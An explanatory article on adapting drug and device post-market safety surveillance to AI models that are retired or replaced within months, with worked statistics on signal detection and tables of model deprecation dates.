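# Monitoring the Safety of AI Models That Are Replaced Every Few Months

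## How drug and device surveillance builds up evidence

Regulators developed post-market surveillance to monitor the safety of medicines and medical devices after they go on sale. For an AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, it means collecting reports of harm, measuring how much people use the model, and working out whether the harm occurs more often among users than it would without the model.

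Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, described a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after reading in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which can cause psychosis, skin changes and poor coordination, and he spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors had no copy of the conversation. They judged from the timing that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, both of which OpenAI has since replaced. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide, with a remark that context matters but no specific health warning. Their test makes the man's account more credible, but it cannot show which model he used or what he read.

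Regulators learn about the harms of drugs and devices by gathering evidence for years on a product that stays much the same. But companies update frontier AI models (the most capable of their time), reroute requests between them and retire them within months, so harm reports and usage counts are spread across many versions, some of them unannounced.

### From a report to a decision

Trials before approval miss many harms. Medical Xpress (2017), in *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval*, reported that most pivotal trials behind US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Such a trial will usually miss a harm that affects one user in 5,000 or takes two years to develop. Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, traced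 when each side effect was added to the official product information of medicines with EU-wide authorisation. Of 110,823 pairings of a medicine with a side effect, 25.5% were added only after the medicine had gone on sale.

Surveillance starts with spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers submit outside any study to describe something bad that happened to someone who used the product. Many such events never reach a database. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) lists reasons health professionals fail to report: they forget, lack time, do not know the reporting system, have conflicts of interest, or doubt that the drug caused the event.

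Even a complete set of reports would give only a count of harms. To calculate a rate, an analyst also needs a denominator, called the exposure, which is the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred. Exposure can be the number of users or, for a chatbot, the number of conversations. Where harm builds up over time, the usual unit is person-time, the number of users multiplied by the average time each used the product. For example, 500,000 people who each take a drug for one month contribute about 41,700 person-years.

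The analyst also needs the background rate, how often the same harm occurs in similar people who do not use the product. If that rate is two cases per 1,000 people per year, the analyst would expect about 83 cases in the example's 41,700 person-years even if the drug caused none, so only an excess over that number is evidence against the drug.

A single case of bromism was worth publishing because the condition's background rate is low. Bromism has been rare since the FDA removed bromide from medicines between 1975 and 1989, so the doctors had reason to look for a specific cause. Suicidal thoughts and psychosis are far more common, with or without chatbot use, so a single report of either after a chatbot conversation is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it.

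A signal is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to justify an investigation. Confirmation is the investigation itself, preferably a study with a known exposure and a comparison group. Action is the regulator's response. *Five years of safety profile of bevacizumab* describes this sequence at the FDA. Clinical reviewers at the FDA evaluate the reports in its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). If they find a potential problem, further evaluation may include studies in other large databases, such as those of the FDA's Sentinel System. The agency can then change the drug's label, restrict its use, inform the public or, in rare cases, take the drug off the market.

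### Disproportionality and the reporting odds ratio

Analysts often have reports but no usable count of exposure, so much signal detection doesn't rely on one. In a disproportionality analysis, they check whether a harm makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on all others. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, call this the most common design for detecting suspected drug reactions in such reports.

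One completed safety investigation concerned semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss. On 3 July 2023 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began a review after reports of suicidal and self-harming thoughts in people who took semaglutide or the related drug liraglutide. No patient who took semaglutide for obesity in the trials had developed suicidal ideation, but the trials offered little guidance because trials typically exclude people with a history of it. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* (Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues, 2024) used VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, which held 36,172,078 reports on 30 August 2023. The paper's totals give the following two-by-two table.

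| | Suicidal ideation | Any other reaction | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide | a = 94 | b = 30,433 | 30,527 |
| All other drugs | c = 77,172 | d = 36,064,379 | 36,141,551 |

The reporting odds ratio is the odds of suicidal ideation among semaglutide reports, a/b, divided by the odds among all other reports, c/d. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* gives the same formula in its usual form, ad/bc:

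(94 × 36,064,379) / (30,433 × 77,172) ≈ 1.44

The published value is 1.45. To find the 95% confidence interval, the analyst first calculates the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm, √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), which is 0.103 here. The analyst then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the logarithm and converts the results back to ratios. This gives 1.18 to 1.77, the same interval Schoretsanitis and colleagues published. By a common convention, a lower limit above 1 is a signal.

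This criterion is only a convention. The skin-reaction study's criteria included a proportional reporting ratio, a closely related measure, of at least 2. Semaglutide's ratio would be about 1.44, so it would not have counted as a signal under those criteria.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the term 1/a, where a is the number of cases (94). The 36 million other reports hardly narrow the interval. If the same semaglutide reports had been split evenly among four separately named products, with 23 or 24 cases each, each product's ratio would still be about 1.44, but its interval would run from about 0.96 to 2.16 and there would be no signal.

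The ratio also depends on the comparison. It was 5.56 against dapagliflozin and 3.86 against metformin, both diabetes drugs. When Schoretsanitis and colleagues removed reports that also mentioned antidepressants, the ratio fell to 1.28, and a second, Bayesian measure no longer met their threshold. A later analysis of the American reports in FAERS, *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events*, found no semaglutide signal. Part of the problem is that such a ratio "reflects the reporting process as much as the drug itself", as the editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* (2026) puts it. The VigiBase data include the first eight weeks after the EMA opened its review, and publicity alone can prompt reports. For such reasons, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns against inferring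 incidence or causation from the results, but defends the method as a fast way to detect rare reactions that have few causes other than drugs.

Checking whether the drugs raised the risk of suicide required studies with a known number of patients. The Medical Letter describes a Sentinel System study of 2,243,138 people who had newly started a drug in either semaglutide's class or dapagliflozin's class. Those taking a drug in semaglutide's class had no higher risk of intentional self-harm than the others. The FDA also analysed 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, according to Deccan Herald's *US FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight loss drugs* (2026). On 13 January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from the labels. On this evidence the alarm was false. Clearing it took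 about two and a half years from the start of the EMA's review, during which the drug's molecule did not change. Many AI models are in service for less time than that.

### How long the evidence has taken

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) took all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them up to February 2017. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US label) and FDA safety communications. Of these medicines, 71 (32.0%) had at least one such event, and the first came at a median of 4.2 years after approval. Because the study included every new approval from that period, it also gives some idea of how often a medicine has a problem that its trials missed.

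Onakpoya and colleagues studied 462 medicines that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn somewhere in the world because of adverse reactions. They looked up when each medicine went on sale, when someone first reported the reaction, and when the first country withdrew the product. For medicines launched after 1960, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first report and 10 years to the first withdrawal. The median time between the report and the withdrawal was 3 years rather than 6, because medians of separate intervals need not add up. The sample included only withdrawn medicines, so these figures do not describe harms that led only to a new warning.

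*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter delay. Accelerated approval lets a drug for a serious condition onto the market based on an indirect marker of benefit. Of 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020, 36 had a later safety action, the first at a median of 2.2 years. The delay is shorter partly because Mooghali and colleagues also counted new entries in the label's "warnings and precautions", which Downing and colleagues did not. Thirty-three of the drugs had such an entry.

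Two smaller studies widen the range. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, examined the 22 drugs that left the Canadian market out of 528 that Health Canada approved between 1990 and 2009. Bennett, Hoque and colleagues (2020), in *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*, chose fifteen drugs and one device because the harm was severe, sales exceeded $1 billion, and the injuries or settlements were very large, so their median should not be applied to an ordinary product.

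| Study | Products | Interval | Median | Middle half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 71 of 222 new US medicines | Approval to first safety event | 4.2 years | 2.5–6.0 years |
| Onakpoya and colleagues | Withdrawn medicines, launch after 1960 | Launch to first reported reaction | 4 years | 1–10 years |
| Onakpoya and colleagues | The same | Launch to first withdrawal | 10 years | 3–19 years |
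| Mooghali and colleagues | 36 of 52 accelerated-approval cancer drugs | Approval to first safety action | 2.2 years | 1.3–3.8 years |
| Lexchin | 22 drugs withdrawn in Canada | Approval to withdrawal | 3.5 years | 1.9–7.9 years |
| Bennett and colleagues | 15 drugs and one device, chosen for severe harm | Approval to first report | 7.5 years | 3–13 years |

Evidence can emerge in less time than any of these medians. Lexchin's list includes the antipsychotic remoxipride, which lasted 231 days, and synthetic salmon calcitonin, which lasted 7,750 days, or more than 21 years. Two other drugs on the list received a serious safety warning 20 days after approval.

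The medians partly reflect latency, the time between exposure and the appearance of the harm. In reports of cancer among people taking drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, the editorial on chronic diseases gives median times to onset of 0.83 to 1.67 years for the newer targeted drugs and 3.58 to 7.08 years for the conventional ones. No surveillance system can detect a cancer before it develops. Slow uptake adds to the delay, since a drug that few people take in its first year will produce few cases whatever its risk. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that larger numbers of users may be one reason why first reports have come sooner in recent decades.

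Weak reporting, some of it deliberate, accounts for another part of the delay. Bennett and colleagues found that the manufacturers of four drugs had paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about very serious reactions. Regulators also take time to decide. Onakpoya and colleagues found that a quicker first report did not lead to a quicker withdrawal, and they point to the difficulty of judging causation and to inconsistent enforcement. The drugs in Bennett and colleagues' study that received a warning did so a median of 7.5 years after the first report.

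Some of these causes of delay would apply to AI more than others. A new model in a popular chatbot can reach millions of people within days, which removes most of the wait to accumulate users. A provider that keeps conversation logs could also find some harms that nobody reports, but neither fast adoption nor logs would make a slow-developing harm appear sooner.

### Devices and their identifiers

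The FDA keeps reports on medical devices in a separate database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Manufacturers must report certain malfunctions, as well as deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Hospitals have a narrower duty to report, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. MAUDE has the same weakness as FAERS, which is that it doesn't count how often devices are used.

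Devices resemble AI systems more closely than drugs do, because manufacturers revise devices while they are on sale. An infusion pump gets new software, or an implant gets a new coating, under the same trade name. US rules deal with this through the unique device identifier, a two-part code on the label and packaging. The first part, the device identifier, identifies the company and the specific version or model. The second, the production identifier, gives details such as the lot, serial number or date of manufacture. The company must assign a new device identifier when a revision creates a new version or model.

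However, the company decides how much a device's specifications and performance can vary before it counts as a new version, so it can release a small revision under an old code. The code helps investigators only if the person who reports the harm records it, as with drug batch numbers.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

A chatbot has no package to print a code on, and several of its parts can change independently. The central part is the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A snapshot is one fixed set of weights that the provider serves under an identifier meant never to change. An alias is a stable name, such as one ending in "latest", that the provider can later point to a different snapshot. Software that calls an alias can therefore receive answers from a new model even though the software's developer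 has changed nothing.

Other components also affect the reply. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider, or the business running the application, places before the user's message, usually where the user can't see it. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen the user's messages or the main model's output, and they can block an answer. A router decides which of several models answers each request, so two people using the same product at the same time may get answers from different models. The reply can also depend on tools such as web search, stored memory of earlier conversations, and inference settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

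Together, these make up the configuration. In surveillance, a version is a configuration that analysts treat as one product, while "snapshot" refers to the weights alone. A new line in the system prompt could make a chatbot ask why someone wants to replace chloride, without any change to the weights. A harm report that identified only the snapshot would then omit what had changed. The bromism report is much less specific, since "ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0" covers two families of models, and OpenAI issued several snapshots in each.

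Researchers who use these systems as tools face the same difficulty. Kefala and colleagues used a language model to read the side-effect sections for their 1,513 medicines. They reported the model family (DeepSeek-V3), the role assigned in the system prompt, and a temperature of zero, and they identified their statistics software by its build number and a 40-character code. But they gave the model's version as "deepseek-chat", the name of the access point, which includes no date or snapshot identifier. Someone repeating the work could install the same statistics software, but could not tell from that name which model weights were used.

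## How long a model version stays in use

How long GPT-5.1, one of the models behind ChatGPT, stays in use depends on what counts as use. The identifier for its weights includes the date 13 November 2025. Its successor, GPT-5.2, came out in December, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), so GPT-5.1 was OpenAI's newest flagship for at most seven weeks. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 11 March 2026 as the day it left ChatGPT, 118 days after the date in the identifier. Other companies' software can still send requests to GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's API (application programming interface), where OpenAI plans to keep it available until 1 April 2027, 504 days after the date in the identifier.

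Anyone monitoring a model's safety therefore has to measure four periods: the time between releases, the time the model is the default in a consumer app, the time it is available through the API, and the time it is in wide use.

### The gap between releases

An analyst can measure the gap between releases by subtracting the release dates of successive models in one product line. Google's Gemini changelog lists the release of Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, 3.6 Flash on 21 July, 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September. The gaps are 63, 23 and 20 days.

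Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date the company might retire each active model. For the six Opus models active in October 2026, those dates run from 24 November 2026 to 22 September 2027. Each date appears to be exactly one year after the model's launch, which would mean that Anthropic launched a new Opus about every 60 days.

Releasing a new model does not take the old one out of service. If a provider launches a model every 60 days and keeps each for a year, about six will be in service at any time, which matches the six Opus models on Anthropic's list. A harm report about "Claude Opus" in October 2026 could therefore concern any of six sets of weights, and the system prompts or classifiers used with them may also differ.

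### Time available through the API

The simplest way to measure an API lifetime is to count the days from the date in the snapshot's identifier to the retirement date. The date in the identifier is not always the launch date, so the result can be off by days or weeks. Google's identifiers often have no date, but its *Gemini deprecations* gives release dates. The table below combines the providers' own dates.

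| Model | Identifier or release date | Notice | Retirement | Days of notice | Days available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 30 Jun 2025 | 5 Jan 2026 | 189 | 676 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 Feb 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 114 | 365 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 62 | 397 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Jun 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 61 | 365 |
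| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 (scheduled) | 61 | 427 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 (scheduled) | 92 | 891 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 (scheduled) | 92 | 640 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 (scheduled) | 183 | 491 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Oct 2026 | 1 Apr 2027 (scheduled) | 182 | 504 |
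| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 18 Feb 2026 | 1 Jun 2026 | 103 | 481 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 26 Feb 2026 | 9 Mar 2026 (redirected) | 11 | 111 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 (redirected) | 0 | 142 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 (redirected) | 0 | 56 |

Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on schedule, according to its list. The dates marked as scheduled could still change; they come from lists that Anthropic published in October 2026 and OpenAI published in November.

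Anthropic has retired ten Claude snapshots whose identifiers include a date. They lasted between 365 and 774 days, with a median of 441. The six from 2024 lasted 371 to 774 days, and the four from 2025 lasted only 365 to 397. This does not prove that lifetimes are getting shorter, because a 2025 model that lasts 700 days would still be in use. Claude Haiku 4.5, dated 1 October 2025, was still active in mid-October 2026, after about 380 days, and could outlast all four of the retired 2025 models.

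Providers promise different amounts of notice before retiring a model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. It gave about six months in January and June 2025, but only 60 to 62 days in each of its five announcements from December 2025 to September 2026. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI makes an exception for safety or compliance concerns. It announced the retirement of its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots 92 days ahead, about half the period it promises for generally available models, and gave no reason in the listing. Google promises advance notice of the exact date but sets no minimum, and describes the dates in its table as the earliest possible.

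Google also stopped serving some models without making requests for them fail. On 8 October 2026, it announced that it had deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and now sent requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Requests for 3.5 Flash went to 3.6 Flash from the same day, and the changelog has no earlier notice of either change. A log that records only the requested model will therefore show "gemini-3.7-flash" for answers that came from 3.8 Flash after that date.

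Published shutdown dates can move in either direction. A developer's forum post, *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, gives 17 June 2026 as the first date Google set for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro. By June 2026, Google's table listed 16 October. On 18 September, Google announced that it would serve the 2.5 models until further notice, but only to people who had already used them. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, developers complained that their requests were failing while the official date was still 16 October.

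Restricting a model to past users makes its safety harder to monitor, even though the model stays online. The remaining users have all chosen to keep using it, and people who had a bad experience early on may have left. An outside investigator who had never used Gemini 2.5 would also be unable to test it.

A model's retirement date may not apply on every platform that sells it. Anthropic's dates cover its own API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry, while Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer found that Google listed no shutdown date for the model on one of its platforms and 20 October 2026 on another. OpenAI may also let some developers keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity. An analyst who assumes that use ends on the main API's retirement date could miss people who still use the model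 through other platforms or dedicated capacity.

All of these counts are for named models, not aliases. Google's alias "gemini-flash-latest" pointed to Gemini 3 Flash Preview from 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash from 19 May, 118 days later. Google Cloud also moves its auto-updated aliases to each new stable model. An alias could last for years while each model behind it lasted a few months, so the alias's age doesn't measure how long evidence on one model has been building up.

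### Time in a consumer app

People who use ChatGPT rather than the API lose access to models much sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users objected (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o again on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are assistants that customers configure themselves.

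The API did not change when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February. OpenAI has scheduled two GPT-4o snapshots, dated 6 August and 20 November 2024, to remain in the API until 14 January 2027, 335 days after the removal. The ChatGPT version may have differed from both snapshots, so tests on them are only indirect evidence about it.

OpenAI justified the removal by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. For every 100 million daily users, that is 100,000 people. According to Thurrott, only paid subscribers had the model selector, so if OpenAI calculated the percentage from all users, it understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. OpenAI's announcement did not include the number of GPT-4o users or their person-time.

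Most people use whatever model the app gives them. By the day of the announcement, the vast majority of usage had shifted to GPT-5.2, a model less than two months old. To measure how long a model is the default, an analyst needs the dates when the provider made it the default and when another model replaced it. Without those, release dates give an estimate. The dates in the identifiers of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are 98 days apart, so if GPT-5.1 became the default on release, GPT-5 had been the default for about 14 weeks. GPT-5 then remained an option in ChatGPT, where it was available for 190 days in total, and OpenAI has scheduled it to stay in the API for 491 days.

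A long conversation can outlast the model it started with. When OpenAI retired the older models, it moved existing conversations to GPT-5.3 Instant or to the Thinking and Pro versions of GPT-5.4. Enterprise and Edu workspaces switch to the newest models automatically but can use older ones for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Someone who returned to the same conversation every week for six months could therefore have received advice from several models.

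### Time in substantial use: scientific papers

A model's availability is a poor indicator of how much people use it. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, measured the use of 62 large language models (LLMs) in research. She collected 108,514 papers that cited the models and used another language model to classify each citation as background or actual use. This identified 22,504 papers that had used a model.

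For each model, Trišović counted the papers that used it in each calendar year and fitted a curve to the counts. She defined time to peak as the model's age when the curve was highest, and lifespan as how long the curve stayed above half its peak.

She then regressed the logarithm of each measure on the release year. The coefficient for time to peak was −0.318, which means that time to peak was about 27% shorter for each later release year (e^−0.318 ≈ 0.73). Lifespan fell by 23% per release year. The combined curve for models released in 2019 peaked after 4.0 years, compared with 1.5 years for models released in 2023.

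One possible objection is that recent models could look shorter-lived even if nothing had changed. Trišović left out models whose use was still rising, since nobody yet knew when they would peak. The data end in 2025, so they cover seven calendar years for a model from 2019 but only three for one from 2023. A model from 2023 that was slow to peak would therefore be left out, while an equally slow one from 2019 would stay in.

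Too few models were left out to explain the result. Only three were still rising, one each from 2020, 2022 and 2023. If the 2023 model eventually peaked after four years, as the 2019 models did, and the 19 models from 2023 in the analysis typically took 1.5 years, adding it would raise the geometric mean for that year only to about 1.6 years.

The models that stayed in the analysis are a bigger concern. Those from 2023 have only three yearly counts each, and Trišović fitted a quadratic curve, which can pass exactly through any three points. A single low count in 2025 can therefore create a peak, and much of the estimated lifespan comes from extending the curve beyond the data. There is also an opposite bias, toward longer lifespans, because Trišović required at least three years of observed use, which excluded any 2023 model that researchers abandoned within two years.

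Trišović tested the effect of short observation periods by leaving out the newest models. Time to peak fell by 27.2% per release year among models with at least two years of data, 23.5% among those with at least three, and 17.9% among those with at least four. She argues that the estimate would have dropped towards zero if short observation had caused the whole trend. It shrank by about a third, which could mean that short observation exaggerates the trend, that the decline is steeper among newer models, or both. The decline is probably real, but 18% is a safer estimate than 27%.

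She also tried defining lifespan by thresholds from 30% to 70% of the peak, and its yearly decline stayed between 22.5% and 22.9%. When she kept only one model from each family, so that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 counted once, time to peak fell by 26.9% a year and lifespan by 21.3%. Adjusting for model size did not weaken either trend.

The study is a poor guide to how long people use a commercial chatbot. Of the 55 models in its subgroup analysis, 53 had open weights, so anyone could download and run them. None of the study's 62 models came out after 2023. Papers also appear months or years after the research behind them. Some old models also remain popular. Research use of GPT-2, released in 2019, was still at 78% of its peak in 2025.

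### Individual users and open-weight models

OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to hundreds of models from different providers, can see when a user stops using a model. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) grouped OpenRouter's users by the month they first used a model and checked how many were still using it later. In the early groups that stayed longest, which started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, about 40% of users were still active in the fifth month. Most other groups left faster, and no group stayed long with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick.

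If users left at a constant rate and 40% remained after five months, half would have left after about 3.8 months. A thousand people who started together would contribute about 270 user-years over the five months, compared with 417 if everyone had stayed. The real retention curves are less regular. Aubakirova and colleagues counted anyone who came back after a break as retained, and some DeepSeek users returned after trying other models.

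These figures may not apply to ordinary chatbot users. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, and some who stopped using a model through OpenRouter may have kept using it directly from its provider. Employees of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote the study, and both companies have a commercial interest in how the market looks.

No provider can retire an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for publicly accessible servers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models. Over 362 days of scans between February 2025 and February 2026, they found 152,137 server addresses and 26,087 model names. Half of the names were visible on 18 days or fewer, but "llama3:latest", "mistral:latest" and "smollm2:135m" appeared on 360 of the 362 days.

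The 18-day median counts the days on which at least one open server listed a name, and the names include thousands of rarely installed models. It therefore does not mean that people typically abandon an open model after 18 days. A listing shows that someone installed the model, but not that anyone used it. Two of the three persistent names are "latest" tags, so servers that list the same name could hold different weights.

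The software used to run the models changed slowly. The most common Ollama version over the year was 0.1.33, from 2024. Xu and colleagues also followed five groups of servers, each running software that predated the fix for a different security flaw. By the end of the study, no more than 2.9% of any group had upgraded at the same address. If the owners of these servers replace models as slowly as they update software, a model with a known safety problem could stay in use long after its developer has released a better one.

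### Choosing the right measure for each task

The gap between releases determines how often a safety team must repeat its tests. If a new Flash model comes out every three weeks, two newer models will be out by the time the team finishes testing one for two months.

The time a model spends as the default matters most for harms among the general public, because that is when it has most of its users. GPT-5 was the default for an estimated 14 weeks.

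An investigator who wants to reproduce a reported harm needs the model to be available through the API. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for ongoing and comparative studies. If a model is retired 61 days after notice, a team that learns of a problem on the day of the notice has 61 days to design and run its tests. A complaint that arrives after retirement may concern a model that nobody outside the company can test. If the provider redirects the old model's name, the test will seem to work, but the answers will come from another model.

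Studying harms that build up with repeated use requires data on how long each person keeps using a model and what they use next. The longest API availability in the table is 891 days, or about 2.4 years, which is shorter than the median of 4.2 years from approval to the first safety event for new US medicines. Few people are likely to use one snapshot for all 891 days. Open-weight models have no retirement date, so monitoring has to continue for as long as people run copies of them.

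## What one version's lifetime can reveal

GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default model for an estimated 14 weeks. Whether that was long enough to find a particular harm depends on how many people used the model, how often the model causes the harm, what share of cases people report, and how often the harm occurs without the model. A safety team with rough values for these can calculate before a release whether monitoring that version alone could detect the harm.

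### The rule of three

Suppose a harm occurs with a small probability p in each unit of exposure, such as one user-year, and that one unit doesn't affect another. The chance of seeing no case in n units is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np). For a 95% chance of at least one case, the chance of none must be 5%:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a harm of 1 per 100,000 user-years, n is 300,000 user-years. Ten million users contribute that much in about 11 days.

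The rule also limits what an absence of cases can prove. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) shows that if a surgical complication has not occurred in n patients, its true risk could still be as high as 3/n, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval when n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without the complication can rule out a risk above 1 in 100, but not one of 1 in 200. Similarly, a model version with no cases in 300,000 user-years could still cause up to one case per 100,000 user-years.

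Both uses of the rule assume that the analyst hears of every case. If people report only 1% of cases, the analyst receives an average of one report per 10 million user-years and needs 30 million user-years to be 95% sure of receiving one. That would take the same ten million users three years. If people reported 10% of cases, the wait would be about 110 days, still longer than GPT-5's time as the default.

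A single report is rarely enough to act on. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) suggests requiring at least four cases before a monitoring system raises a signal. For a 95% chance of seeing four or more cases, the expected number must be 7.75, so the exposure needed rises from 3/p to 7.75/p. In the example, the wait grows from 11 days to 28 if every case is reported, and from three years to almost eight if 1% of cases are.

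### When the harm also has other causes

The rule of three works best for harms that almost never happen without the product. For other harms, the analyst has to look for an excess over the background rate.

Let μ be the number of background cases expected among users during the monitoring period. If the product is harmless, the count varies around μ with a standard deviation of about √μ. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore signals when the count exceeds μ + 1.645√μ. If the product multiplies the rate by R, the count averages Rμ, with a standard deviation of √(Rμ). Power is the chance that the test signals when the harm is real. For 80% power, the signal threshold has to lie 0.842 standard deviations below that higher average:

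Rμ − 0.842√(Rμ) = μ + 1.645√μ

which gives

μ = [(1.645 + 0.842√R) / (R − 1)]²

For a rate ratio of 1.5, μ is about 29. If the condition affects 1 in 100,000 people a year without the product, ten million users would have 100 background cases a year. At that rate, 29 cases would take 106 days to accumulate, about a week longer than GPT-5 was the default.

Now suppose five versions share those 106 days equally. Each lasts about 21 days, close to the 23 and 20 days between Google's Flash releases in the summer of 2026. Each version then has only 5.8 expected background cases, and the power of each separate test falls to 36%.

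These figures use a normal approximation, which treats the count as continuous even though counts are whole numbers. An exact calculation with the Poisson distribution gives lower power, especially for the short-lived versions.

| | One version for 106 days | Each of five versions for 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Expected background cases | 29 | 5.8 |
| Average cases if the rate ratio is 1.5 | 43.5 | 8.7 |
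| Cases needed for a signal | 39 | 11 |
| Chance of a false alarm | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Power, normal approximation | 80% | 36% |
| Power, exact | 77% | 26% |

The exact test first reaches 80% power at slightly more than 30 expected cases.

Running five tests, each with a 26% chance of detecting the harm, does not make up for splitting the data. If all five versions carry the same risk, the chance that at least one test detects it is 78%. But the chance of at least one false alarm when all five are harmless also rises, to 16%. Bringing that back below 5% means requiring 13 cases per version instead of 11. The chance that at least one test detects the harm then drops to 42%, compared with 77% for a single test of all the data.

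All of these calculations assume that the analyst knows the background rate and the exposure exactly, that nobody misses a case, that cases occur independently, and that a user's risk is the same on the first day as on the hundredth.

### Checking the data every week

A safety team would not want to wait 106 days before looking at the data. But if it runs an ordinary 5% test every week, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 52 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 93%. Weekly tests of accumulating data overlap, so the real probability is lower, but still well above 5%.

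Vaccine researchers handle this with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. *Post licensure surveillance of influenza vaccines in the Vaccine Safety Datalink*, by Li, Stewart and colleagues, describes its weekly use on health records from a group of US healthcare organisations. Before monitoring starts, the analyst sets the number of expected background cases at which it will stop. At each look, the analyst compares the number of cases observed so far, c, with the number expected, μ.

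The test asks how much better the count fits a raised rate than the background rate. Under the Poisson distribution, the likelihood of c cases at R times the background rate, divided by their likelihood at the background rate, is e^((1−R)μ) × R^c. This ratio is largest when R equals c/μ. Putting that value in and taking the logarithm gives the test statistic:

LLR = μ − c + c × ln(c/μ)

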